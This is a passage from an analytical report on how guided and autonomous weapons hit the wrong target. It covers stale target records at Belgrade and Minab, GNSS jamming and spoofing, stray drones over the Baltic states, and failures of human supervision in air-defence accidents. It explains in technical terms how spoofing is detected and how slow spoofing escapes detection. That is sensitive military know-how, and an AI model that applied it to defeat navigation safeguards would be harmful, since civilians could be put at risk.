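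The coordinates were in a valid format and marked a real place close to the enemy. A readback by the crew would not have revealed the error, because the controller would have heard the same coordinates he had sent. Comparing the target with his own position would have revealed it at once, because the distance between them was practically zero. The receiver could have made that comparison automatically, or required him to confirm the target again after a restart.

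### The wrong building in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed an attack on the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which was a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that July that an officer had the correct street address but estimated the building's position on an image from the numbering on parallel streets. This is a rough method for finding one's way on land, and it led him to the wrong building.

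No reviewer located the headquarters again by a better method. They compared the coordinates with databases of protected sites, which still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Tenet said that satellite images did not reveal the error either, because they showed no flag or seal on the building. One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues before the attack, but senior managers did not hear of his doubts in time. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident, but if Tenet's account is right, the number of reviewers made little difference because they all relied on the same outdated information about the embassy.

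### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern city of Minab, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. A Tomahawk is semi-autonomous because it steers itself to a place people have chosen. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, which adds up to 156. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, cites Iranian state media's higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

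The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) cited officials who said the review had been nearly complete for several months. ABC Color reported that the Pentagon still had not released the findings at the end of November. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, linked the impact to an American strike when he testified in May. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in June, "I don't think it was us."

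#### A school with a military label

The school had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 showed both still on the same site. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, Zee News reports.

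In 2019, an American analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the remark had no effect because the analyst had used a digital tool with no connection to the official targeting database, and nobody passed the remark on to commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times in the following years without updating the database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering information by hand. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said MIDB could not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the two now run side by side.

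The Los Angeles Times cites reporting that targeting staff were using images that had not been updated for seven years. If that figure is right, the images dated from about 2019, when the fence, the separate entrance and the football pitch were already there, so the age of the images would not explain the mistake. To catch it, someone had to look at the images and question the building's existing label.

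CNN reported in July that commanders who wanted to move quickly had also ignored alerts in the target-development platform that old records needed rechecking, according to Aydogan. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites like this one largely unchecked. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to Straight Arrow News. This account is consistent with the story of the lost remark. An alert about an old record gives staff a reason to check the site, even though it doesn't tell them that the building is a school.

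A commander in a hurry may dismiss these alerts because most old records are still correct. If, for example, 400 of 1,000 target records carry the alert and two of those 400 sites have become civilian, only one alert in 200 points to a civilian site. But checking the latest image of each flagged site for ten minutes would take about 67 hours of work, which nine analysts could finish in an eight-hour shift. At Minab, ten minutes might have been enough, since the signs of a school were visible from above.

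A thorough update takes far longer. The Los Angeles Times reports that when relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence staff set out to renew several thousand outdated target records there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Commanders who cannot wait that long can still postpone attacks on fixed sites that nobody has looked at recently. A day's delay usually matters less for a building than for a mobile missile launcher, which can move in the meantime.

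#### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners had prepared targets beforehand, so this average does not measure how long they spent on each one. But officials said the pace left less time to complete checks before approval, according to Zee News.

To work at this speed, Centcom used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, and helps staff work through possible targets. Officials familiar with the investigation said some Centcom staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to identify old or conflicting intelligence. A Bloomberg News investigation, summarised by The Straits Times, lists over-reliance on artificial intelligence as a contributing cause, along with flawed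 intelligence and outdated images.

This was not an autonomous choice of target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* finds no evidence in the available reporting that an AI system decided to attack the school, and Cooper has said that people kept the final decision on what to hit and when. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data tools had caused the mistake. It added that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

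Palantir denies that its software was at fault. In a statement that Zee News quotes, the company said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". The denial is compatible with the officials' account. Nobody was searching for outdated records if staff left that task to Maven and Palantir had never promised that Maven would do it.

Maven's contribution is hard to judge. The wrong label was in the database before the war, and planners copying it by hand would have had the same coordinates. But without the software, they would probably have prepared fewer targets in the same time and might have looked at each one more closely. The unpublished review may contain better evidence, such as who opened the school's record and what they saw on the screen.

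#### The intended point of impact

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the strike was aimed at the school building, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from the attack on the nearby compound. This supports the view that the missiles flew correctly to coordinates that somebody should have removed from the target list.

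The mission also found that the United States had acted on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site without verifying it adequately. American officials' accounts don't mention a commander, and the claim is hard to reconcile with their description of a fixed site that nobody had looked at recently. The two accounts could both be true if planners received a report about the compound and then used the old record to decide which buildings belonged to it. In either case, they needed to check the building's current use. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The US State Department said it gives the report no credibility.

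The military had about ten years to correct the record, starting when the fence went up, and an analyst wrote down the evidence seven years before the strike. The missile's flight would have added an hour or so at most. Newer Tomahawks can accept a different target in flight, but somebody would first have had to learn about the school in that time. A camera on the missile might not have helped. Some cruise missiles check their position by comparing the ground with stored images, and this would probably have confirmed that the missile had reached its assigned building. An official told the Associated Press, whose reconstruction appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the American military had evidence almost immediately after the strike that the school site had been hit.

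#### Changes since the strike

Palantir has since developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it, according to Zee News. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, and under the new version commands should consider criteria for positively identifying a target. In June it introduced an AI project to find anomalies in target records, for instance by automatically comparing them with public sites such as Google Maps, the Los Angeles Times reports. Whether such tools would prevent another Minab depends on how many outdated records they find and how many sound ones they flag by mistake. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published those figures.

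There must also be enough staff with the time to read an automated warning about a school and the authority to take the target off the list. Straight Arrow News reports that before the war, the Pentagon cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that it later refilled a handful of the posts. There is no evidence that the old team would have reviewed this building.

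### Which checks catch which errors

In a read-back, the person who receives coordinates repeats them to the sender. A range check compares the numbers with fixed limits, such as a maximum of 59 for the seconds in a coordinate or a minimum distance from friendly troops. In a map check, someone plots the coordinates on a map and compares that location with the description of the target. Each check catches only some types of error.

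| Check | Format or typing error | Receiver's own position (2001) | Wrong building (Belgrade) | Changed use (Minab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | Yes, if it arose in copying | No | No | No |
| Range check | Only large or impossible values | Yes, the distance is near zero | No | No |
| Map check | Usually | Yes | Only if the map labels the embassy | Only if the map is newer than the record |
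| No-strike list | Only if the point falls on a listed site | No | Only with the current address | Only if the school is on it |
| Fresh imagery | If somebody compares it with the intended target | If it shows friendly troops | No, the building looked ordinary | Yes |
| Independent second source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A read-back catches a format error only if people say the units aloud. "Thirty, fifty" can sound right to two people who have different positions in mind, while "thirty decimal five zero minutes" leaves little room for confusion.

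In the American system, no-strike lists are not a fully separate safeguard, because they and the target lists both draw on MIDB, the national database, according to the doctrine that the Los Angeles Times describes. If MIDB lists a school as a naval site, that mistake can both keep the school available as a target and keep it off the no-strike list. Comparing the two lists then shows no conflict. The Belgrade reviewers had a similar problem, because their lists protected the embassy's old address.

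Independent second sources existed for both buildings. Diplomats in Belgrade knew where the Chinese embassy was. The school in Minab had a website, and Stewart and Ali report that archived copies show the school next to the Revolutionary Guard compound. However, an enemy could label a headquarters as a school on an online map, so public sources are better used to prompt a closer look than to remove targets automatically.

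American doctrine already provides for such a closer look through target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. Vetting is optional under the doctrine, although a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Los Angeles Times reported that Centcom did vet targets before the war. Either officials did not vet the school, or they did and failed to recognise it as a school. If they did not vet it, requiring vetting for every fixed target would address the problem. If they looked at the building and approved it anyway, they needed better information or more time.

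Staff using an autonomous weapon have to check a whole area. If they examine a square of 2 by 2 kilometres, find no civilian vehicles or radars that the weapon could mistake for its target, and then enter coordinates that the format error shifts by 617 metres, about 31% of the area the weapon searches will be unexamined. The weapon may still do no harm, because it attacks only what matches its target profile, whereas a satellite-guided bomb hits the wrong point whatever is there. But if the unexamined strip contains a civilian airport radar, the weapon may attack it even though its sensors and software work as designed.

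## False position in flight: jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

A weapon with the right target coordinates can still go to the wrong place if its reading of its own position is false. This affects satellite-guided bombs and autonomous weapons that rely on their position to stay inside their permitted search area. The error usually begins after launch, so it can be corrected only during the rest of the flight, whereas there may be years to correct an outdated target record.

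### How a weapon works out its position

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites, converts those times into distances, and uses the distances to calculate its position. It needs at least four satellites because it must calculate the exact time as well as its position in three dimensions. GPS is the American system, and GNSS is the general term for all such systems.

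Inertial navigation uses no outside signals. Sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point. An enemy transmitter cannot falsify these measurements, but small errors in them build up.

Many guided weapons combine satellite and inertial navigation. JDAM, an American kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, receives its starting position and speed from the aircraft that drops it. Its inertial sensors then track its movement, and GPS readings correct the sensors' drift. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38*, at least half of the bombs land within 5 metres of their coordinates with GPS, and within 30 metres without it on flights of up to 100 seconds.

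The software usually gives more weight to the less uncertain estimate. Suppose the standard deviation, or typical error, is 12 metres for the position predicted from the inertial sensors and 9 metres for the satellite position. A Kalman filter, the standard method for combining them, moves the estimate 144 / (144 + 81) = 64% of the way from the predicted position to the satellite position. This works well when the satellite readings are genuine, but it also lets false readings pull the weapon off course.

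### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with a stronger transmission. This takes little power, because GPS signals travel about 20,200 km and are very weak when they arrive. *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a 10-kilowatt Russian jammer with a range of up to 30 km. By its rough figures, the jamming signal at that distance is more than ten million times as strong as the GPS signal.

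Spoofing feeds the receiver false signals that look genuine, so it calculates the wrong position. A jammed receiver usually detects that it has lost the satellites, and the weapon can switch to inertial navigation, but a spoofed receiver may detect nothing unusual. It could report that it is accurate to 5 metres when it is 500 metres off course.

### The consistency test

False satellite readings should disagree with the inertial sensors, which spoofing does not affect, as *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) explains. Some disagreement is normal, so the software has to decide whether it is larger than ordinary errors would produce:

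> test value = (satellite position − predicted position)² / expected variance of the difference

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. With the errors above, it is 144 + 81 = 225, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 15 metres. If the satellite reading is suddenly 60 metres north of the predicted position, the result is:

> 60² / 15² = 3,600 / 225 = 16

If the errors follow the usual bell curve, genuine readings give a value above 6.63 only 1% of the time. Since 16 is far above this limit, the software rejects the reading. With the same limit, it would reject any difference of more than about 39 metres. (A test that combines the north–south and east–west differences needs a limit of 9.21 for the same 1%.)

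A weapon that runs this test once a second for ten minutes will reject about six genuine readings. Skipping those readings does little harm, but aborting after each rejection would be a serious problem. The test also cannot show which of the two estimates is wrong, because a faulty inertial sensor would produce the same disagreement.

A spoofing test's speed matters as much as its accuracy. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (Clements, Yoder and Humphreys, 2022) cites two earlier methods that compared positions and needed 15 seconds and 3 minutes to detect spoofing. A drone flying at 30 m/s would cover 450 metres and 5.4 km in those times. The paper's own method compares the phase of the satellites' radio waves with the phase predicted from inertial sensor measurements, which reveals differences of less than a centimetre. When a car hits a bump, its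 antenna rises by a few centimetres, and the inertial sensors register a movement that a spoofer cannot predict. The method detected simulated attacks within two seconds on recordings from drives around Austin, Texas.

Wind gusts shake an aircraft in a similarly unpredictable way, so the idea could carry over to weapons. However, the test also used a second receiver at a fixed position nearby, which a weapon over enemy territory would probably not have.

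A small error that grows gradually is harder to catch than a sudden jump. The software predicts the weapon's position partly from earlier satellite readings, so accepting slightly false readings makes its prediction slightly false too. Later false readings then appear consistent with that prediction.

Receivers can also compare positions calculated from different groups of satellites. This reveals a single faulty satellite, but not a spoofer who imitates all of them consistently. *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024) adds onboard sensors and other radio signals, such as those from wireless networks, to the comparison. According to its analysis, detection is feasible only if enough of these sources remain uncompromised.

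### The cost of relying on inertial navigation

A weapon that has lost or rejected the satellite signal can continue on its inertial sensors, but its position becomes less certain with every second. Suppose one sensor reads 0.0098 m/s² too much, a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity. A tilt of 0.06 degrees that the software does not account for would be enough to cause this. The position error is ½*at*², the same formula that gives the distance of a sideways manoeuvre:

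| Time without satellite navigation | Position error |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 18 m |
| 100 seconds | about 49 m |
| 5 minutes | about 440 m |

The Air Force's figure of 30 metres after up to 100 seconds suggests that JDAM's sensors are somewhat more accurate than this. An error of 440 metres could put a bomb in a different neighbourhood, or shift the 2-by-2-kilometre search area in the earlier example so that 22% of it covers unchecked ground.

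The weapon can at least estimate how large this error might be, because its designers can measure how quickly the sensors drift. It can therefore detect when its position is too uncertain for an attack, even though it cannot determine its true position.

Drift also makes slow spoofing harder to detect. To keep false readings out of its prediction, the software could maintain a second estimate from the inertial sensors alone. But if that estimate has a standard deviation of 440 metres after five minutes, a difference of 60 metres gives a test value of only about 0.02, which is normal.

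### Protecting the signal or replacing it

Armed forces can use authenticated signals, which let a receiver check that a transmission is genuine. RUSI reports that upgraded JDAM receivers accept only encrypted military GPS signals, which a spoofer cannot easily imitate. But a strong enough jammer can still overpower them, and an electronic warfare expert told RUSI that an enemy might be able to rebroadcast genuine signals to mislead a receiver.

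A directional antenna can ignore signals from the direction of a jammer while still receiving satellites elsewhere in the sky. This is often enough, since a receiver needs four satellites to fix its position and usually has more in view. Several jammers in different directions are much harder to block.

A weapon can also find its position without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images or a terrain map. If a bend in a river appears 200 metres to the left of where it should be, the software can correct its position estimate by that amount. Accuracy depends on how detailed the images are and how precisely the weapon measures its own tilt. From a height of 500 metres, a one-degree tilt error shifts the apparent position of the ground by about 9 metres. Open water and snow offer few features to match, and heavy bombing can change a town until it no longer resembles its stored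 image.

Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, compares the terrain with an internal map and has another navigation system besides GPS. In a 2024 Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, Ukrainian officials said this made the missile less susceptible to Russian jamming, but they gave no figure for its accuracy.

### Guided munitions in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best public evidence of what jamming does to guided weapons, in this case semi-autonomous ones.

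Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, had the sharpest decline. Kyiv Post cites Ukrainian reports, based on nearly 3,000 shells, that show the hit rate falling from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August and attribute the fall to jamming. Jamming may not explain the whole decline, because Ukrainian crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and observers did not see where many of them landed. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that did not use GPS, also became less effective for unclear reasons. According to The Japan Times (2024), two artillery commanders said the Ukrainian military stopped using the affected weapons because of the problem.

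The Sun Journal reports that JDAM bombs began missing their targets by 20 metres to 1.2 km within weeks of their introduction in February 2023. The manufacturer supplied an improved version in May, but Russia stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July. The rate was still above 60% for much of the year.

Jamming alone could account for misses as large as 1.2 km, although spoofing could too. The Air Force's figure of 30 metres is for a flight of 100 seconds, but Ukraine received an extended-range version that can glide for 80 km, which takes more than five minutes at an assumed speed of 250 m/s. In that time, the sensor error in the example above would grow to about 500 metres. Russian jamming also disrupted the navigation of Ukrainian aircraft, so some bombs may have started with false data. If the aircraft passed on a speed that was wrong by 2 m/s, this would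 add another 640 metres.

The GBU-39, a small bomb dropped from aircraft, hit its target nearly 90% of the time, while a version launched from the ground proved ineffective. A Pentagon official blamed jamming, along with tactical and logistical problems, for the failure of a weapon that experts took to be the ground-launched version. Ukrainian officials said that jamming could make rockets from HIMARS, an American launcher, miss by 15 metres or more. One official gave the example of a rocket missing a pontoon bridge and landing in the water. In a street, a similar miss could hit nearby people or buildings. These figures do not measure how many of the missed shots hit civilians.

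### Drones that strayed across borders

In 2025 and 2026, Ukrainian attack drones on their way to Russian ports and other targets repeatedly came down in neighbouring countries. Officials often blamed jamming within hours, but investigators have rarely been able to confirm it.

The strongest case comes from Finland, where four armed drones crashed in the countryside in March and April 2026. Police and border guards concluded that strong satellite navigation jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had diverted them, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. The investigators examined the drones, analysed observation data and exchanged information with Ukraine, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia confirma que los drones caídos en primavera fueron desviados electrónicamente* (2026). Traficom, Finland's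 communications regulator, had independently recorded more interference that spring, as its *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) reports.

Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) presents even this finding as an assessment of how the jamming and weather affected the drones' navigation. Wind could have contributed, because a drone that loses its satellite signal and only holds its heading and airspeed will drift with the air around it. A crosswind of 10 m/s would carry it 36 km off course in an hour.

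The evidence is much weaker in an Estonian case, where jamming is a plausible but unproven explanation. On 25 March 2026, a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station, less than 50 km from a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. The commander of the Estonian forces said the same day that Russian electronic warfare had likely played a part, according to ERR News' *EDF commander*. The head of the security service confirmed that the drone was Ukrainian, as Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports. But prosecutors later closed the case because the fragments were too badly damaged to establish where the drone came from, according to ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident*.

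Two days after a drone crashed in an Estonian field in August 2025, ERR News' *Suspected Ukrainian combat drone parts found in Estonian field* reported that the security service suspected Russian jamming, based on "very preliminary data". Investigators eventually concluded that the drone was Ukrainian and had probably entered Latvia from Russia before flying straight into Estonia. They could not establish its exact route without evidence from Russia, ERR News' *Crashed drone in Tartu County* reports. When a Romanian fighter jet shot down a drone over Estonia in May 2026, the defence minister said only that it was "most likely" a jammed Ukrainian one, according to WTOP News' *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* (2026).

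By December 2026, Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones entering its airspace, six of which fell on its territory. *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that Defence Minister Martin Herem listed route-setting mistakes, technical faults and Russian air defences as possible causes. A mistake in the route would be a coordinate error made before launch, which protection against jamming would not prevent. Herem had no confirmed explanation for a drone that arrived through Lithuania and Latvia on 11 November. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace that night, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

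Officials also disagree about whether Russia sends drones into these countries on purpose. A Ukrainian spokesman said that it does, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. An Estonian intelligence officer said in 2025 that the jamming was meant to protect Russian sites. The crashes do not show which account is right, because defensive jamming may also send a drone into Estonia by accident.

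### When only an outside observer can notice

A weapon can detect that it is lost if the satellite signal disappears, if its position suddenly jumps, or if the ground does not match its stored images. It may not detect a false position that builds up slowly. It may also miss a false starting position passed on by the aircraft that launched it if the satellite signal is then jammed, because its inertial sensors cannot reveal the error.

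An operator watching a map may not notice that a drone is being spoofed. If the map shows the position the drone reports, the drone will appear to be on its route even when it isn't. The operator needs separate evidence, such as a camera image of a lake where the map shows a motorway.

Radar can supply a weapon's true position because it measures the weapon from outside, but low-flying drones are hard to follow. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. Ground stations can also warn of interference. Traficom's *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* describes a network that detects and locates interfering signals across Finland. Such a warning gives operators a reason to distrust satellite navigation in that area but does not show which weapon is off course.

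The people who see the weapon may also be unable to stop it. On the night of the Auvere strike, Latvian radar detected another stray drone about ten minutes before it exploded in the east of the country. That was about fifty times as long as the drone operator in the earlier example needed to abort. But the Latvians had not launched the drone and presumably could not send it commands. They would have had to reach its operators in Ukraine, who would then have needed a working radio link to the drone.

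## The human supervisor: noticing the error and deciding to stop

The Latvian radar crews could see the stray drone but could not stop it. A weapon's own supervisor may have a working stop button and still fail to press it in time, because nothing looks wrong or because they decide a few seconds too late. The best public evidence of how this happens comes from inquiries into air-defence accidents. The people involved were defending a ship, a battery or a city, so the parallel with an attack drone is only partial.

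### Approving an attack and vetoing one

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, distinguish five levels of human control. At the third level, a program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack. At the fourth, the program selects and attacks targets without approval while a person watches and can override it. A drone that needs approval for every target is in effect semi-autonomous, while one whose attacks a supervisor can only veto is autonomous.

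An approval rule and a veto rule differ most when the supervisor does nothing. Suppose a drone picks out a vehicle while its supervisor is dealing with another alarm. The drone keeps circling if it needs approval, but dives to attack if the supervisor only has a veto. An approval rule therefore protects civilians when the supervisor is distracted, overloaded or cut off, but not when the supervisor accepts the machine's mistaken target and approves the attack.

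Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally require a person to choose the target. They might accept a person having only a veto over systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot at incoming rockets. They treat loitering, swarming and learned behaviour as reasons for stricter control, so they would be least willing to accept a veto alone for a swarm of drones looking for trucks.

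### What the supervisor needs

The ICRC calls for supervisors to have awareness, time and a means of intervening. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a review of research on human control, says they also need to understand how the system reaches its decisions. In practice, the supervisor of a weapon has to see the relevant information, understand it and have the authority to act.

A supervisor needs to see the object itself and its surroundings. Someone who sees only a map symbol labelled "army truck, 92%" cannot notice the red cross on the roof. Information from outside the weapon matters too, such as a flight timetable or a report from an aid agency. Fatigue makes people miss things even when the picture is good. Supervising a weapon that is nearly always right is similar to the task in experiments that the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, in which volunteers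 watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% after that.

Understanding a targeting decision means knowing why the software chose this object and what it cannot distinguish. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to require weapons to give operators this information in a form people can follow. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is most harmful at this stage. A supervisor may have contrary evidence on the screen and not look for it because the machine has already supplied an answer.

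Authority means the supervisor can stop the attack without asking anyone. If the drone operator in the earlier example also has to call a headquarters that takes 30 seconds to reply, the drone will have hit the ambulance before the answer comes. A supervisor who expects punishment for a false abort may hesitate just as long.

Time pressure makes it harder to notice an error and decide to stop. In the essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, notes that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. She also cites research in which people under time pressure failed to weigh all the relevant information. She concludes that asking someone to monitor a weapon until impact, with the option of aborting, invites human error.

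### Three air-defence cases

#### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner, but the crew identified it as hostile and the captain decided to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes between first detection and the shot.

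The tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily and was at about 13,500 feet when the first missile hit, but the crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them. This belief began when an operator picked up a single military identification signal and attributed it to the airliner. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the Iranian air force also used the airport where the airliner had taken off. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airport and had to move its search range by hand to follow the airliner.

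Shortly before the shot, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own console must have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are sure of what is happening reject data that do not fit.

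A mix-up over track numbers may also have contributed. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, explains that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, the answer he received described the jet. The tapes lend this some support. One console briefly called up the old number and showed a speed of 448 knots. The crew later reported that their target had been flying at 445 knots, when the airliner was flying at about 380.

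There was plenty of contrary evidence. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. A sailor checked the timetable but did not find the flight, partly because of a 27-minute delay and a time-zone difference. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the contact was an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed the cruiser's more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture.

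The captain of the Vincennes had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and less than a minute once the aircraft was within ten miles. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, which was long enough for his adviser to glance at a readout. The captain was busy with a gun battle against Iranian boats, and his large display could not show current altitudes.

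It is less certain that the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last false report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it determined the captain's decision, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered any warnings. Either way, automation bias does not explain the false altitude. The investigation found that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on what Aegis showed.

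#### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In the two Patriot shootdowns during the Iraq war, the computers misclassified aircraft and the crews accepted the classifications. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. On the screen, it appeared to be heading straight for the crew. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

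The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them much broader than the threat from Iraq required. An automatic identification signal would have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault unknown to its crew. The aircraft was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to base, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture that might have led them to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

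The crew would probably have discovered the error if they had waited, since the software was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed procedures. The British findings suggest that those procedures were part of the problem.

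On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Their agreement may have been weak evidence, because the two batteries used the same type of equipment and the command centre acted on their reports. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command did not explain the misidentification in its summary. It wrote that staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor, but neither the number of seconds they had nor a full account of any contrary evidence appears to be public.

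The command centre ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to go to launch status. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* explains that this was so dangerous because the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once its launchers were ready, without a separate order to shoot. Keeping the launchers on standby had worked like an approval rule. A single order removed it and left the crew with a veto and hardly any time to use it.

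#### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had moved their mobile launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, so every direction it displayed was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but on the operator's screen it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

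Civilian air traffic controllers knew about the flight. The unit could have found the misalignment before the flight took off by comparing the displayed direction of any known aircraft with its true direction. According to the Iranian investigators, the operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired roughly 40 seconds later, although the rules prohibited firing without approval. The Revolutionary Guard's aerospace commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Canada, which had many citizens on board, objected that the Iranian report did not adequately explain why the shootdown happened.

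If the Iranian account is right, the approval rule failed because a frightened operator took the lack of a reply as permission to fire. A weapon that physically could not fire without a code from the centre would not have shot down the airliner. But it would also have left the unit defenceless against a real missile whenever the link failed, which is why armed forces hesitate to build weapons that way.

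Telling operators to trust their machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the machine's data were more accurate than the crew's beliefs. In all three cases, the crew needed a quick check that did not depend on the first mistake. The air-defence crews also had an unusually strong reason not to wait for one, because they thought they were about to be hit. The supervisor of a drone hunting for trucks is seldom in that position, so they can usually let a doubtful target go.

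### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that people sometimes accept a machine's mistake, but not how often. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate. Half of them also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, about 59% of the students who had it responded correctly, compared with 97% of those without it. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

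The participants were students in a laboratory, not a trained crew, and pressing the wrong key could not kill anyone. But the contrary evidence was also easier to find than it would be in combat.

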